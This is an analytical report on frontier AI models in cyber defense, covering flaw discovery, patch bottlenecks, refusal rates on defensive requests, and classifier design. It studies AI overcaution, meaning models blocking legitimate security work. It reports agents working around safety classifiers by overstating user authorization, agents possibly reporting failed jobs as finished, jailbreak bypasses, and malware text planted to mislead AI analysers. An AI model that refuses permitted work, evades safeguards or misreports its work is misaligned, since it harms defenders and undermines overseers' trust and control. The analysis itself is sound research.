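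OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that two European Union cybersecurity bodies, ENISA and CERT-EU, examined 27 software projects with several frontier models, and that maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 issues they assessed. The result is favorable, but OpenAI supplied some of the models and had reason to publicize it. Overall, the evidence supports the claim that frontier models find real flaws in large numbers. It does not justify treating every finding labeled "critical" as critical, and a project like curl may gain little from a scan while having more reports to read.

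### The repair bottleneck

How quickly a flaw gets fixed depends heavily on who owns the code. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Over a longer period, open-source maintainers patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the fact that businesses were fixing their own code, while volunteers were handling reports from outside. The businesses used a model that anyone could buy, so a lack of access to Mythos Preview does not explain why the volunteers patched fewer flaws.

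Volunteers were already overloaded. curl's lead developer said that security reports had doubled in a year, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic's own review was also slow. By September, Garrity had found 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them.

Anthropic responded in October by sending unreviewed findings directly to projects that ask for them. This avoids the wait for review, but maintainers have to check the findings themselves. Anthropic recommends the service only for teams that can already keep up with serious reports, so it is least suited to the projects most likely to have neglected flaws.

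Supplying the fix along with the report should help more. OpenAI does this with the security company Trail of Bits in a program called Patch the Planet. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026), a Brazilian report from October 25, lists 1,995 findings in 68 projects, 679 written patches and 466 that maintainers had accepted. The accepted patches equal 23% of findings, about twice the share of Anthropic's reported flaws with a patch, although the two programs count findings differently. Patches also need checking, because they can break or slow something that worked before. Trail of Bits examined more than 130 merged changes and found 21 such regressions, none of which weakened a security protection.

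A merged patch still has to be deployed. During its sprint, OpenAI discovered that some fixes its engineers had accepted were not yet running on all its machines, even though it controls those machines. A software company depends on its customers to install its updates. In May, one release from Palo Alto Networks, which makes network security products, contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and each customer had to test and install them.

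A small hospital or water utility may not have that person. In August, technology leaders signed an open letter on cyber defense that asked governments to fund "essential services that lack the staff or budget to act". The following week, OpenAI announced $1 billion in subsidized model access, training and technical help in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. The training and technical help may be more useful to such places than the model. A utility that cannot take its control system offline to install an update gains little from a longer list of flaws, and may do better to isolate the system from the internet.

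Many small institutions will benefit indirectly, when their suppliers use the models and send them repaired software. Anthropic chose many of its June partners for this reason. Estimates of the benefit should therefore cover the number of organizations with access, the ability of suppliers to write fixes, and the ability of institutions such as hospitals to install them.

### The claim of a limited period

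The August letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, also predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated within months, and said that defenders had limited time to prepare. Its more than 100 signatories included leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). OpenAI's October blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, calls this the "defender's window", a brief period in which advances in AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last.

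Several signatories sell the tools that they urge everyone to adopt. The underlying argument doesn't depend on their motives, though. Defenders with early access have a head start until attackers obtain something equivalent, and any flaw that is still open at that point is exposed:

exposure = repair time − head start (or zero, if repair takes less time than the head start)

The head start and the repair both begin when defenders get the model, and the repair ends only when users have installed the fix. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the head start is 12 weeks. If the repair takes 8 weeks, there is no exposure, but if it takes 20 weeks, attackers have 8 weeks to find and use the flaw. Lengthening the head start or shortening the repair by 8 weeks would remove that exposure.

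The two remedies differ in who controls them. A developer can restrict its own model for as long as it likes, but the head start ends when another company releases a comparable one. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to reach Mythos Preview's level within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 arrived sooner, which made the head start roughly 20 weeks on the skills where the two models were close.

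The 20-week head start ended before maintainers had patched some open-source software. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had patched only 75 such flaws by then, and the average presumably leaves out slower repairs that were still unfinished. By November 2, 30 weeks after the launch, almost 4,500 reported flaws had no known patch, although some of the reports were recent. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) says that Anthropic was also holding undisclosed reports of serious flaws that had passed its 90-day deadline.

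In response, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, starting in January 2027. It made the change because it increasingly sees other people's models find the same bugs. The shorter deadline pushes maintainers to fix flaws faster, but if they miss it, attackers learn about a flaw that is still open. Anthropic allows exceptions for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update.

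The formula also leaves out the clues that published fixes give attackers. The Atlantic Council reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the core of Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. So if attackers had not already found a flaw, the head start may end the day the patch comes out. This hardly affects a company whose computers update overnight, but a company that tests each update for two months is exposed for most of that time. Having many fixes for AI-discovered flaws also gives attackers more flaws to choose from.

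### Whether more capability favors attackers or defenders

The offense-defense balance describes which side gains more when both get better tools. Attackers have one advantage because a single usable flaw may be enough to get in, while defenders have to fix every flaw. But repairs are permanent and benefit everyone who installs them.

A simple model shows how these effects interact. Suppose that a program's owner has repaired a share *f* of the flaws that current models can find, and an attacker independently discovers *k* of those flaws at random. The chance that at least one of the attacker's flaws still works is:

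1 − *f*^*k*

If the owner has repaired 90% of the flaws, an attacker who finds one has a 10% chance that it still works. An attacker with a better model who finds ten has a 65% chance that at least one works. The owner has to repair 99% to bring that risk back to about 10%. Better models therefore favor attackers unless nearly all the flaws are repaired. Open-source maintainers had repaired 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported, and at that level even a weak attacker would probably succeed.

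Defenders of real systems have two advantages that this model leaves out. Many flaws are useless alone, so an attacker has to combine several. Attackers and defenders with similar AI models also tend to find the same flaws, as Anthropic's experience of repeated discoveries suggests, so defenders' repairs are more likely to cover the flaws that attackers would have used. However, the model describes only one program, and an attacker who doesn't care whom to rob can search thousands for the one with the slowest repairs.

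This freedom to choose is largely why Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to favor attackers, and they cite two 2025 papers in support, one by Potter and colleagues and one by Carlini and colleagues. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is more optimistic in *The Defender's Window*. He expects models to write far more secure code than people do, and to prove mathematically that a program has the security properties its designers intended. Both would leave fewer flaws in new software for defenders to repair. Anthropic also expects defenders to benefit in the end, but warns of new risks during the period when people discover flaws quickly and patch them slowly.

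These views are compatible, because Zhuo and colleagues are mostly concerned with old and neglected systems, while Brockman's hopes depend on new code. A company that writes its own software and updates its own servers could be better off within months of getting a strong model. A hospital with a ten-year-old scanner that its manufacturer no longer supports would have to wait until it could afford a replacement.

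## Measuring how much legitimate security work is blocked

Access to a model helps a defender only if the model answers. To find out how often safeguards get in the way, an evaluator needs the false-positive rate:

false-positive rate = legitimate requests blocked ÷ all legitimate requests

It is hard to measure how much legitimate security work is blocked. A developer can count the requests it blocks but usually can't tell which came from defenders. Defenders know what they intended, but each sees only their own blocks, and those who are annoyed are the most likely to report them.

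### A test in which every user was a defender

Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data and testing company, avoided this problem by collecting requests from an event where only defenders were asking. In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of US students protect live computer systems while professional red teams attack them. The researchers took 2,390 prompts from the competition and examined how three models from 2024 answered. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a typical refusal phrase, such as "I'm unable to" or "against my guidelines".

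The program counted 291 refusals, or 12.2%. The rate varied a lot by model and by task.

| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 6.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

It is odd that system hardening had the highest refusal rate, at 43.8%, because it means tightening a system's settings to make it harder to attack. The study doesn't give the number of prompts for each task, and it may be small, since seven refusals in sixteen prompts would give the same rate. The zero refusal rate for log analysis is easier to understand, because people can ask about logs without mentioning attacks.

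#### Attack vocabulary

Campbell and colleagues listed eleven words associated with attacks, including "exploit", "payload" and "bypass". Models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained one of these words and 11.2% of the rest. They conclude that alarming language makes refusal more likely even when the purpose is defensive.

However, the words account for few of the refusals. If a share *x* of the prompts contained them, then

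30.5*x* + 11.2(1 − *x*) = 12.2

which makes *x* about 5%, or some 120 prompts. Only about 36 of the 291 refusals came from those prompts. The other seven-eighths came from prompts with none of the words.

The researchers also trained programs to predict which prompts the models would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program that used only the presence of attack words or a claim of authorization scored 0.572. One that used a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827. The models therefore seem to have reacted more to what a request was about than to particular words, so milder wording would give a defender only limited help.

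#### Claims of authorization

Models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they were authorized, for instance by mentioning the "blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of other prompts. Students who said this may have been asking for riskier things. To check, the researchers used automatic rewriting to remove the claims, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This test is the closest the study comes to an experiment, since most of its other comparisons are between different prompts and show only correlation.

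The result is based on few cases. By the same arithmetic as before, roughly 130 prompts contained a claim of authorization, so removing it prevented about ten refusals. The study's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both an attack word and a claim of authorization, comes from about ten prompts. The appendix also describes rewriting prompts that the models had already refused. If the researchers rewrote only those, the refusal rate could only fall, and it would have fallen somewhat even without rewriting, because a model's answers vary between tries. The study does not report resubmitting the prompts in their original wording, which would have measured this effect.

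Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, adds that models were somewhat more willing to help when a student described damage already under way. The effect disappeared if the prompt also contained attack words or a claim of authorization. Campbell gives no figures for this.

#### Errors in the count

Searching for phrases produces errors in both directions. The program counted any answer containing "potentially malicious" as a refusal, but a model might well use those words after analyzing a suspicious file, so the 34.3% figure for malware analysis is probably too high. The program would also miss vague, useless answers that contained none of the phrases.

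Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. The program had marked 100 of them as refusals, while the researchers found 70. Since the two agreed on 160 answers, the program must have wrongly marked 35 and missed five. Campbell and colleagues infer that their published rates are upper bounds, but that doesn't quite follow. A random sample of 200 should have contained about 24 marked answers, so they probably chose half the sample from the marked ones. In the full data, unmarked answers are far more common, and so are missed refusals:

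65% of 291 marked answers + 5% of 2,099 unmarked answers ≈ 294 refusals

That nearly matches the original count, though an estimate based on five missed refusals is unreliable. The overall rate of 12.2% may be about right even if the rates for particular tasks are not.

It is less clear how far the result applies to professionals, because students under attack and short of time may phrase things differently from a hospital's security staff. Some requests were also not narrowly defensive. One student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train teammates. That is a legitimate use, but an AI developer might still choose to block it. The study also does not show how much the refusals hurt the teams. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result.

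### Newer models

The models in that study were two years old when Fable 5 was released, and newer ones often refuse much less. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) reports a test of eight recent models from US companies, which worked as agents on 20 hacking challenges, five times each. Six of the models refused at most 5% of the time, and three of those, including Claude Opus 4.5, never refused. The models were meant to notice that the target was a live system and decline to attack it, and they did so in 18 of the 800 runs.

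GPT-5.2 was the exception, with a refusal rate of 62%, but it had identified the live system before only 13 of those refusals. A model can therefore refuse many defenders without being much better at telling an attack from an exercise.

Developers have moved much of the blocking from the model to separate classifiers, so a test has to include both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports a test of harmless requests on sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas. The model refused none of them when reached directly through the API, and 0.34% on the company's consumer site. But Anthropic ran this test without the additional classifiers that public users face, so a security team using the finished product could still be blocked often.

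The same document gives a reason to doubt that the 2024 finding about authorization still holds. Anthropic found that the underlying model was somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization it could not verify. That would spare honest defenders some refusals, but it would also help people who falsely claim to be authorized.

One product's refusal rate also can't be used to estimate another's. In biology, *RefusalBench* (2026) found that refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95% across models.

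### Complaints and figures after Fable 5's launch

Security researchers began complaining as soon as Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, wrote that the model rejected anything even "tangentially cyber related", including a request to read a blog post. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, the security veteran Matt Suiche found that asking for secure code set off the safeguards. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that routine incident response and basic forensic work went to the older Opus 4.8.

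These blocks appear to be mistakes even by Anthropic's own standard. Anthropic lists secure coding, incident response and log analysis among the benign uses its classifiers are not intended to block. It has also acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad.

Complaints show that the classifiers blocked ordinary defensive work, but not how often, since few people post about a request that worked. When Fable 5 returned in July, it had a new classifier to stop the technique that Amazon's researchers had reported. Anthropic warned that this would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

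#### A small share of all sessions

At launch, Anthropic put fallback at fewer than 5% of sessions. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US took this for a false-positive rate and objected that legitimate security prompts had triggered the safeguards much more often in testing. The practitioner said that even references to CVEs, the catalog numbers of publicly known flaws, frequently triggered them.

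Both accounts can be true, because the 5% is a share of all users' sessions and not of security sessions.

Suppose that security work makes up a share *s* of all sessions, and that the safeguards trigger in 5% of all sessions. Then the share of security sessions affected could be as high as:

5% ÷ *s*

If a tenth of sessions involve security, the safeguards could be affecting half of them. If only 4% do, the safeguards could be affecting all of them. The share of security sessions affected could also be low, because the 5% includes blocks on biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic's launch announcement does not give *s*, the share of sessions that involve security, and without it the 5% hardly narrows the range of possibilities.

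Counting sessions also hides repeated blocks. A programmer who is blocked once in an afternoon and an incident responder who is blocked thirty times each count as one affected session.

#### The 60% reduction

ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reported a 60% reduction in false positives in cybersecurity with the release of Fable 5.1. But the software vendor Waxell quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Code users could expect "around 60% fewer interventions per session". Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also describes a cut in interventions, and only for some users.

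An intervention can be correct, so a drop in interventions is not necessarily a drop in mistakes. Interventions also fall when a developer changes its rules. Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for flaws, and some of the reduction may come from that decision rather than from a more accurate classifier. Defenders benefit either way, but only a more accurate classifier would reduce both wrongly blocked work and missed misuse. The practical effect also depends on the starting rate, which is missing. A 60% drop from ten interventions per session to four would change a team's day, while the same percentage drop from 0.5 to 0.2 might go unnoticed.

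For the system card, Anthropic sampled security-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8, had an AI grader pick out the purely defensive ones, and measured how many each newer model's safeguards would block. Fable 5.1's safeguards would have blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. This test comes closer to measuring false positives than the 60% figure does, and closer to everyday professional work than the student competition does.

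The sample from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 may still understate how much legitimate work is blocked, because people who were blocked too often had reason to stop using those models before Anthropic took it. Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in SC Media, stayed with the older Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis of exploit code, so the sample contains none of Krell's work.

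Anthropic also defines a false positive narrowly, as a block on something the classifier was not intended to block. Blocking a red team that has its client's written permission does not count, because Anthropic intends to block most such work for the general public. An outsider who counted these blocks as false positives, since they stop legitimate work, would get a higher rate from the same sessions.

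### Emergencies and agents

When a safety measure blocks an answer, the defender loses the difference in value between that answer and the best substitute. For a Fable user, the substitute is usually an answer from Opus 4.8, which is good enough for many questions. The loss is greater when the substitute model also refuses or the defender has no time to look for another.

Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into its systems during an internal test. Its staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze and needed to show a model the real commands and attack code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial models' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part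 of the work. The attacking models' safeguards had been reduced and did not block them in this way.

The team switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The refusals therefore delayed the team by the time it took to switch, which Hugging Face does not state, and may have lowered the quality of the work. Running the model itself also kept the records, which contained stolen passwords and keys, inside the company. But Hugging Face's business is hosting AI models, and a hospital would have found it much harder to set one up during a break-in. In an article for SANS, Lee, who helped write a post-mortem of the incident, advises organizations to test an open-weight model before they need it. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was no argument against safety measures on commercial models.

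One incident illustrates why an average block rate can mislead, because responders need help most when they have the most dangerous material to submit. It isn't enough to estimate how often responders are blocked.

#### Agents working alone

A person whose request is refused can rephrase it, explain more or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues argue that an agent working alone may be unable to do any of these things, and might even report a job as finished when one step failed.

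Small block rates also add up over a long job. If a safeguard blocks a share *p* of steps at random, the chance that an agent gets through *n* steps without a block is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If only 1% of steps were blocked, an agent would complete a 200-step job without interruption about 13% of the time. At the rates measured in the student competition, an agent that had to investigate an incident, analyze the malware and harden the system would complete all three tasks without being blocked about 30% of the time. Both estimates assume that blocks occur at random. In practice, a job that triggers one block is more likely to trigger another, so more jobs would finish without a block than estimated, but security jobs would be blocked more often.

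Contrary to the argument's assumption, a blocked agent does not always give up. Fallback lets it continue with a weaker model, so the work may be worse rather than left undone. Agents also sometimes look for a way around the block. In its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These and a few related problems appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. Even so, they suggest that mistakenly blocking an agent can cause a safety problem as well as a delay.

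### Text planted in malware to trigger refusals

If a model refuses to examine dangerous material, an attacker might trigger a refusal on purpose. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, by WWT, an IT services company that sells security advice, claims that attackers now routinely add text on forbidden subjects to their malware so that a defender's model declines to read the file.

Some attackers have probably tried to set off AI models' safety filters to cause refusals, but the evidence WWT cites does not establish that this is routine. WWT describes a 2025 sample from the security company Check Point as the first malware with instructions for an AI reader, but those instructions were meant to make the model call the file benign, not refuse to analyze it. WWT also cites a Cloudflare test in which detection accuracy fell to as low as 12%. That test combined messages addressed to AI models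 with malicious code buried in large files, so it does not isolate the effect of refusals. The most relevant support is a list of techniques seen in real attacks, compiled by Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42. WWT says the list includes setting off a model's safety filters.

Two experiments tested whether planting risky-looking material in code makes AI models refuse to analyze it. *Acoda* (2026) added such material to ten pieces of code and asked two small, older models to analyze each one three times. Both models sometimes refused, but less than half the time. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, which recognized inert planted text as irrelevant in all seven tests. It refused every time a readable file contained functions that actually behaved like malware, but the researchers ran only three to five trials of each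 kind.

The malware alone can make a strong model refuse, so the planted text may be unnecessary. A separate classifier might be easier to trigger than the model it protects, but these experiments did not test one. Opus 4.6 has no classifier that blocks security requests.

A company that scans files with AI should not treat a file as clean because the model refused to read it, whatever the reason for the refusal. WWT's advice to pair the model with conventional scanning tools is sensible even if WWT exaggerates the threat.

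### Designing a better measurement

A good test would send realistic requests, which experts had sorted by task, to the finished product with its classifiers switched on. Evaluators would send each request several times because answers vary. People would read at least a sample of the answers to catch useless ones that contain no refusal phrase.

The test also has to include harmful requests, or a model that refused nothing would get a perfect score. The strictness that led Fable 5 to block many legitimate requests also provided some protection. SC Media reports that Anthropic's automated attacks, which mostly used simple tasks, succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8.

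A single test result can be evidence that safeguards prevent misuse and also suggest that they block legitimate work. The security company Gray Swan had an automated attacker put 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions to Fable 5.1. The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. This is evidence of strong safeguards, as Anthropic says, but a defender with a legitimate reason to ask the other 98 dual-use questions might also have got nothing useful.

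#### Weighting errors by task

A raw count of blocked requests gives a blocked debugging question the same weight as a blocked request from someone responding to an ongoing break-in. Suppose that defenders send 9,000 debugging requests and 1,000 incident-response requests. One classifier blocks 5% of each, or 500 requests in total. Another blocks 1% of the debugging requests and 20% of the incident-response requests, or 290 in total, so it looks much better by number of false positives. If a blocked debugging request does one unit of damage and a blocked incident-response request does 20, the second classifier does nearly three times as much damage as the first (4,090 units versus 1,450).

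The same weighting applies to harmful requests that get through:

cost of errors = (blocked legitimate requests × value lost per request) + (harmful requests allowed × harm added per request)

An evaluator would work this out for each task and add up the results. Linder and colleagues propose five properties of a request that could help set the weights. Two concern the defensive value of an answer, namely how much it would improve security and how often legitimate users ask for it. Two concern its offensive value, namely how much of an attack it would complete and how much harm that attack could do. The fifth, technical complexity, is how much expertise the answer supplies, and it affects both. For example, they judge that scanning private code for common flaws contributes little to an attack, but writing an exploit for each flaw contributes a meaningful part of one.

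The framework is described as organized expert judgment rather than objective measurement, so two evaluators could reasonably choose different weights. Publishing the weights would at least let a hospital substitute its own and recalculate the result.

#### Testing verified authorization

Campbell and colleagues tested only claims that students typed into a prompt, so their result doesn't show how a safeguard would treat authorization that the developer had checked. An evaluator could test this by sending identical requests from an ordinary account, from an ordinary account with a typed claim, and from an account whose owner the developer had verified.

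A user's typed claim to be a security professional should make little difference to whether a request is blocked, because an attacker can copy it. Verification should make a large difference for work that the developer has agreed to allow, since vetting incident responders is pointless if they still can't get their malware analyzed. It should make no difference for work that the developer prohibits for everyone.

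## Deciding which requests to block for the general public

Most people who use a public model have no verified status, so the developer has to judge their requests by content alone. It needs a policy that lists the activities to block and a filter that applies it. Every filter makes mistakes, so the developer also has to decide whether it would rather block too much or too little.

### Anthropic's four categories

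After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a four-category list of what the model's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block.

| Category | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system with permission), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Blocked |
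| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find, testing encryption protocols | Often allowed, though a large fraction is blocked |
| Benign use | Secure coding, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Allowed, except by mistake |

Anthropic prohibits activities, such as writing ransomware, that offer attackers far more than they offer defenders. High-risk activities are part of security professionals' daily work, so Anthropic said it would block them only until it had better ways to limit them to people it knew to be legitimate. Ordinary users are blocked from both, so the distinction between prohibited and high-risk activities mainly matters to vetted users, who can be authorized for a penetration test but not for ransomware.

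Low-risk activities are ones that people use more for defense than for attack. Anthropic puts most flaw-finding in this category, citing the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more from a responsibly published flaw than attackers do. Benign activities have little or no potential for abuse.

### Requests that fit the categories badly

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, including evading security software and copying data out of a network. A bank's red team might disguise a harmless program to see whether the bank's antivirus software detects it, or send dummy customer records to an outside server to test an alarm. Anthropic prohibits these techniques anyway because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks. Most of the banned accounts it studied had used Claude to disguise files or code, which supports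 the second reason. But defenders most need to rehearse against the techniques that attackers use often.

Security assessments of industrial control systems, telephone networks and payment systems count as high-risk, which is understandable given what an attack on a water plant could do. But this also means an engineer at the plant can't use Fable 5 to test its controls without special access.

The rule on flaw-finding is the most unusual. Anthropic applied the counterfactual test directly, aiming to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find and to allow the rest. The drawback is that the public gets little from Fable 5's greater skill at finding flaws. The boundary should also move whenever a competitor releases a stronger model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 in August.

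The rule is also hard to apply. Someone who asks a model to check a file for flaws doesn't know how well hidden they are, and the classifier doesn't have that information either. Amazon's researchers used the bypass they reported in June to get Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 were among those that found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The flaws were therefore low-risk by Anthropic's rule, but the company established this by running a series of models during a two-week review, whereas a classifier has to decide while the user waits.

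### What later versions changed

Anthropic replaced this rule in its next models with one that is easier to check. Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model that followed Fable 5, is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that customers receive. Anthropic extended the rule to all users of Fable 5.1 in September, reasoning that people who search binaries for flaws are more often attackers, who don't have the source code.

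A classifier can usually detect which kind of file a user has supplied, so it no longer has to estimate how difficult a flaw is. But the new rule favors organizations that write software over those that buy it. A hospital with an old scanner has only the binary, and if the manufacturer has stopped supporting the device, there may be nobody else looking for its flaws. Attackers, meanwhile, can have Fable 5.1 search the source code of any open-source project for flaws.

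Allowing Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code probably removed a large share of the blocks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* predicted that the model's classifiers would intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, its safeguards otherwise matched Fable 5's. If that was the only difference, most of what Fable 5 had been blocking was searches for flaws in source code. But the announcement also calls the classifiers proportionally less restrictive, so a smaller safety margin may explain some of the drop.

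Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards equally robust. Anthropic measured this drop differently from the earlier 60% reduction for Fable 5.1, so the two are probably not comparable. If they were, Fable 5.2 would block about 16% as much as Fable 5 did. It still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing.

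### The safety margin

Fable 5.1's filter works in two stages. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and sends anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a second AI model. The second model decides whether to block that traffic, taking the probe's result into account.

Anthropic sets this filter to block anything that doesn't look very clearly safe. The resulting safety margin includes many requests in the low-risk category, so the classifiers block a large fraction of requests that Anthropic does not find very worrying.

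Because of the margin, the filter still blocks a harmful request that it rates as somewhat safer than it is. A weak jailbreak, which misleads the filter only slightly, will unlock something in the margin, such as a routine search for flaws, but not exploit writing. Anthropic classified Amazon's bypass, and every other jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June, as minor in this sense. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its tests on other models support it in Amazon's case.

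Anthropic widened the margin again for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, but reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. Both can be true because the margin starts where the prohibited and high-risk activities end, and Anthropic had just moved a very common activity out of the high-risk category. It had also retrained the classifier to recognize ordinary defensive work better.

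#### What a stricter filter costs

In a hypothetical example of the trade-off, a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. A strict filter catches 99% of the malicious requests and blocks 5% of the legitimate ones. A looser filter catches 95% and blocks 1%.

| | Strict filter | Looser filter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests stopped | 990 | 950 | 40 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 49,950 | 9,990 | 39,960 |

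The strict filter blocks 39,960 more legitimate requests in order to stop 40 more malicious ones:

39,960 ÷ 40 = 999

It is therefore worth having only if one missed malicious request costs more than 999 wrongful blocks.

Wrongly blocking 999 requests to stop one harmful one may be worthwhile. If each wrongful block wastes $5 of a programmer's time, the 999 cost about $5,000. The strict filter would break even if one in a thousand of the harmful requests it stops would otherwise have caused a $5 million break-in.

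The ratio also depends heavily on how rare attackers are. If 10,000 of the million requests were malicious, the strict filter would be justified if missing one of them were at least as harmful as 99 wrongful blocks. If only 100 were malicious, a miss would have to be at least as harmful as 9,999 wrongful blocks. A setting that is sensible for a model that attracts criminals could therefore be excessive for other models.

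Persistent attackers strengthen the case for the strict filter. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 40% chance of getting past the looser filter at least once and a 10% chance with the strict one. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from each block, but repeated attempts can still turn a modest difference per request into a large one.

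#### Who could know the ratio

Nobody has all the information needed to work out the ratio. The developer knows how many requests it blocked, but it can't count the malicious ones it failed to recognize, and it rarely learns what happened afterwards. A security team knows how a block affected its own work. Police, insurers and incident investigators see the damage from attacks, but they often can't tell whether a model's answer contributed.

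Monitoring can provide some of the information needed to decide which requests to block. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude briefly assesses the safety of each conversation after it answers. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier also makes mistakes, so the share of all real misuse that the method catches may differ from 78%.

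At those rates, the method would flag 780 of the 1,000 malicious requests in the illustration, along with 9,990 legitimate ones. Only about 7% of its flags would be correct. That would make it a worse blocking filter than the looser one above, which catches more at the same false-positive rate. But a false flag in monitoring takes some of a reviewer's time at most, and doesn't interrupt users' work. A developer can therefore tolerate many more false flags and use the results to estimate how much misuse its filter lets through. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that others had missed.

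A developer that sets a filter accepts some ratio of harmless requests blocked to harmful requests caught, whether or not it has calculated that ratio. If it published the estimated catch rate and false-positive rate at several settings, outsiders could dispute its choice. Anthropic publishes a coverage test in which Fable 5.1's classifiers got the top score for flagging harmful examples, but a perfect result doesn't show how much protection would be lost if the safety margin were narrower.

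### Ways to restrict a model

The harm from wrongly blocking a request depends partly on what happens to the user afterwards, so the method of restriction affects how strict a developer can reasonably be.

#### Training the model to refuse

A trained refusal needs no separate system and can take the whole conversation into account, but it is less reliable. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its extra classifiers on harmful requests in 16 policy areas, and the model avoided assisting with the harm 94.7% of the time. The rate rose to 99.5% on Anthropic's consumer site, where the model also receives standing instructions from the company. Most of the shortfall relative to Opus 5 concerned illegal drugs rather than hacking, so the test is weak evidence about cybersecurity in particular.

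Refusal training also leaves the underlying skill in place, so anyone who gets around a refusal can use it. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, and with its safeguards off it wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in an older version of Firefox.

#### Classifiers and open fallback

A developer can switch a classifier off for approved users, which is hard to do with behavior trained into the model. Classifiers also let the developer send a blocked request to another model instead of refusing it. Anthropic argues that users have a far better experience with an answer from Opus 4.8 than with an outright refusal from Fable 5.

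Fallback adds little risk, because attackers could already use Opus 4.8 directly. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers triggered so consistently on hacking tasks that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly as well as Opus 4.8. Fallback also reduces the harm of wrongful blocks. If the older model's answer is 80% as useful to a legitimate user as the newer model's, then 999 wrongful blocks do as much harm as about 200 complete refusals. Defenders working on the hardest problems benefit least, because the weaker model may be no use to them.

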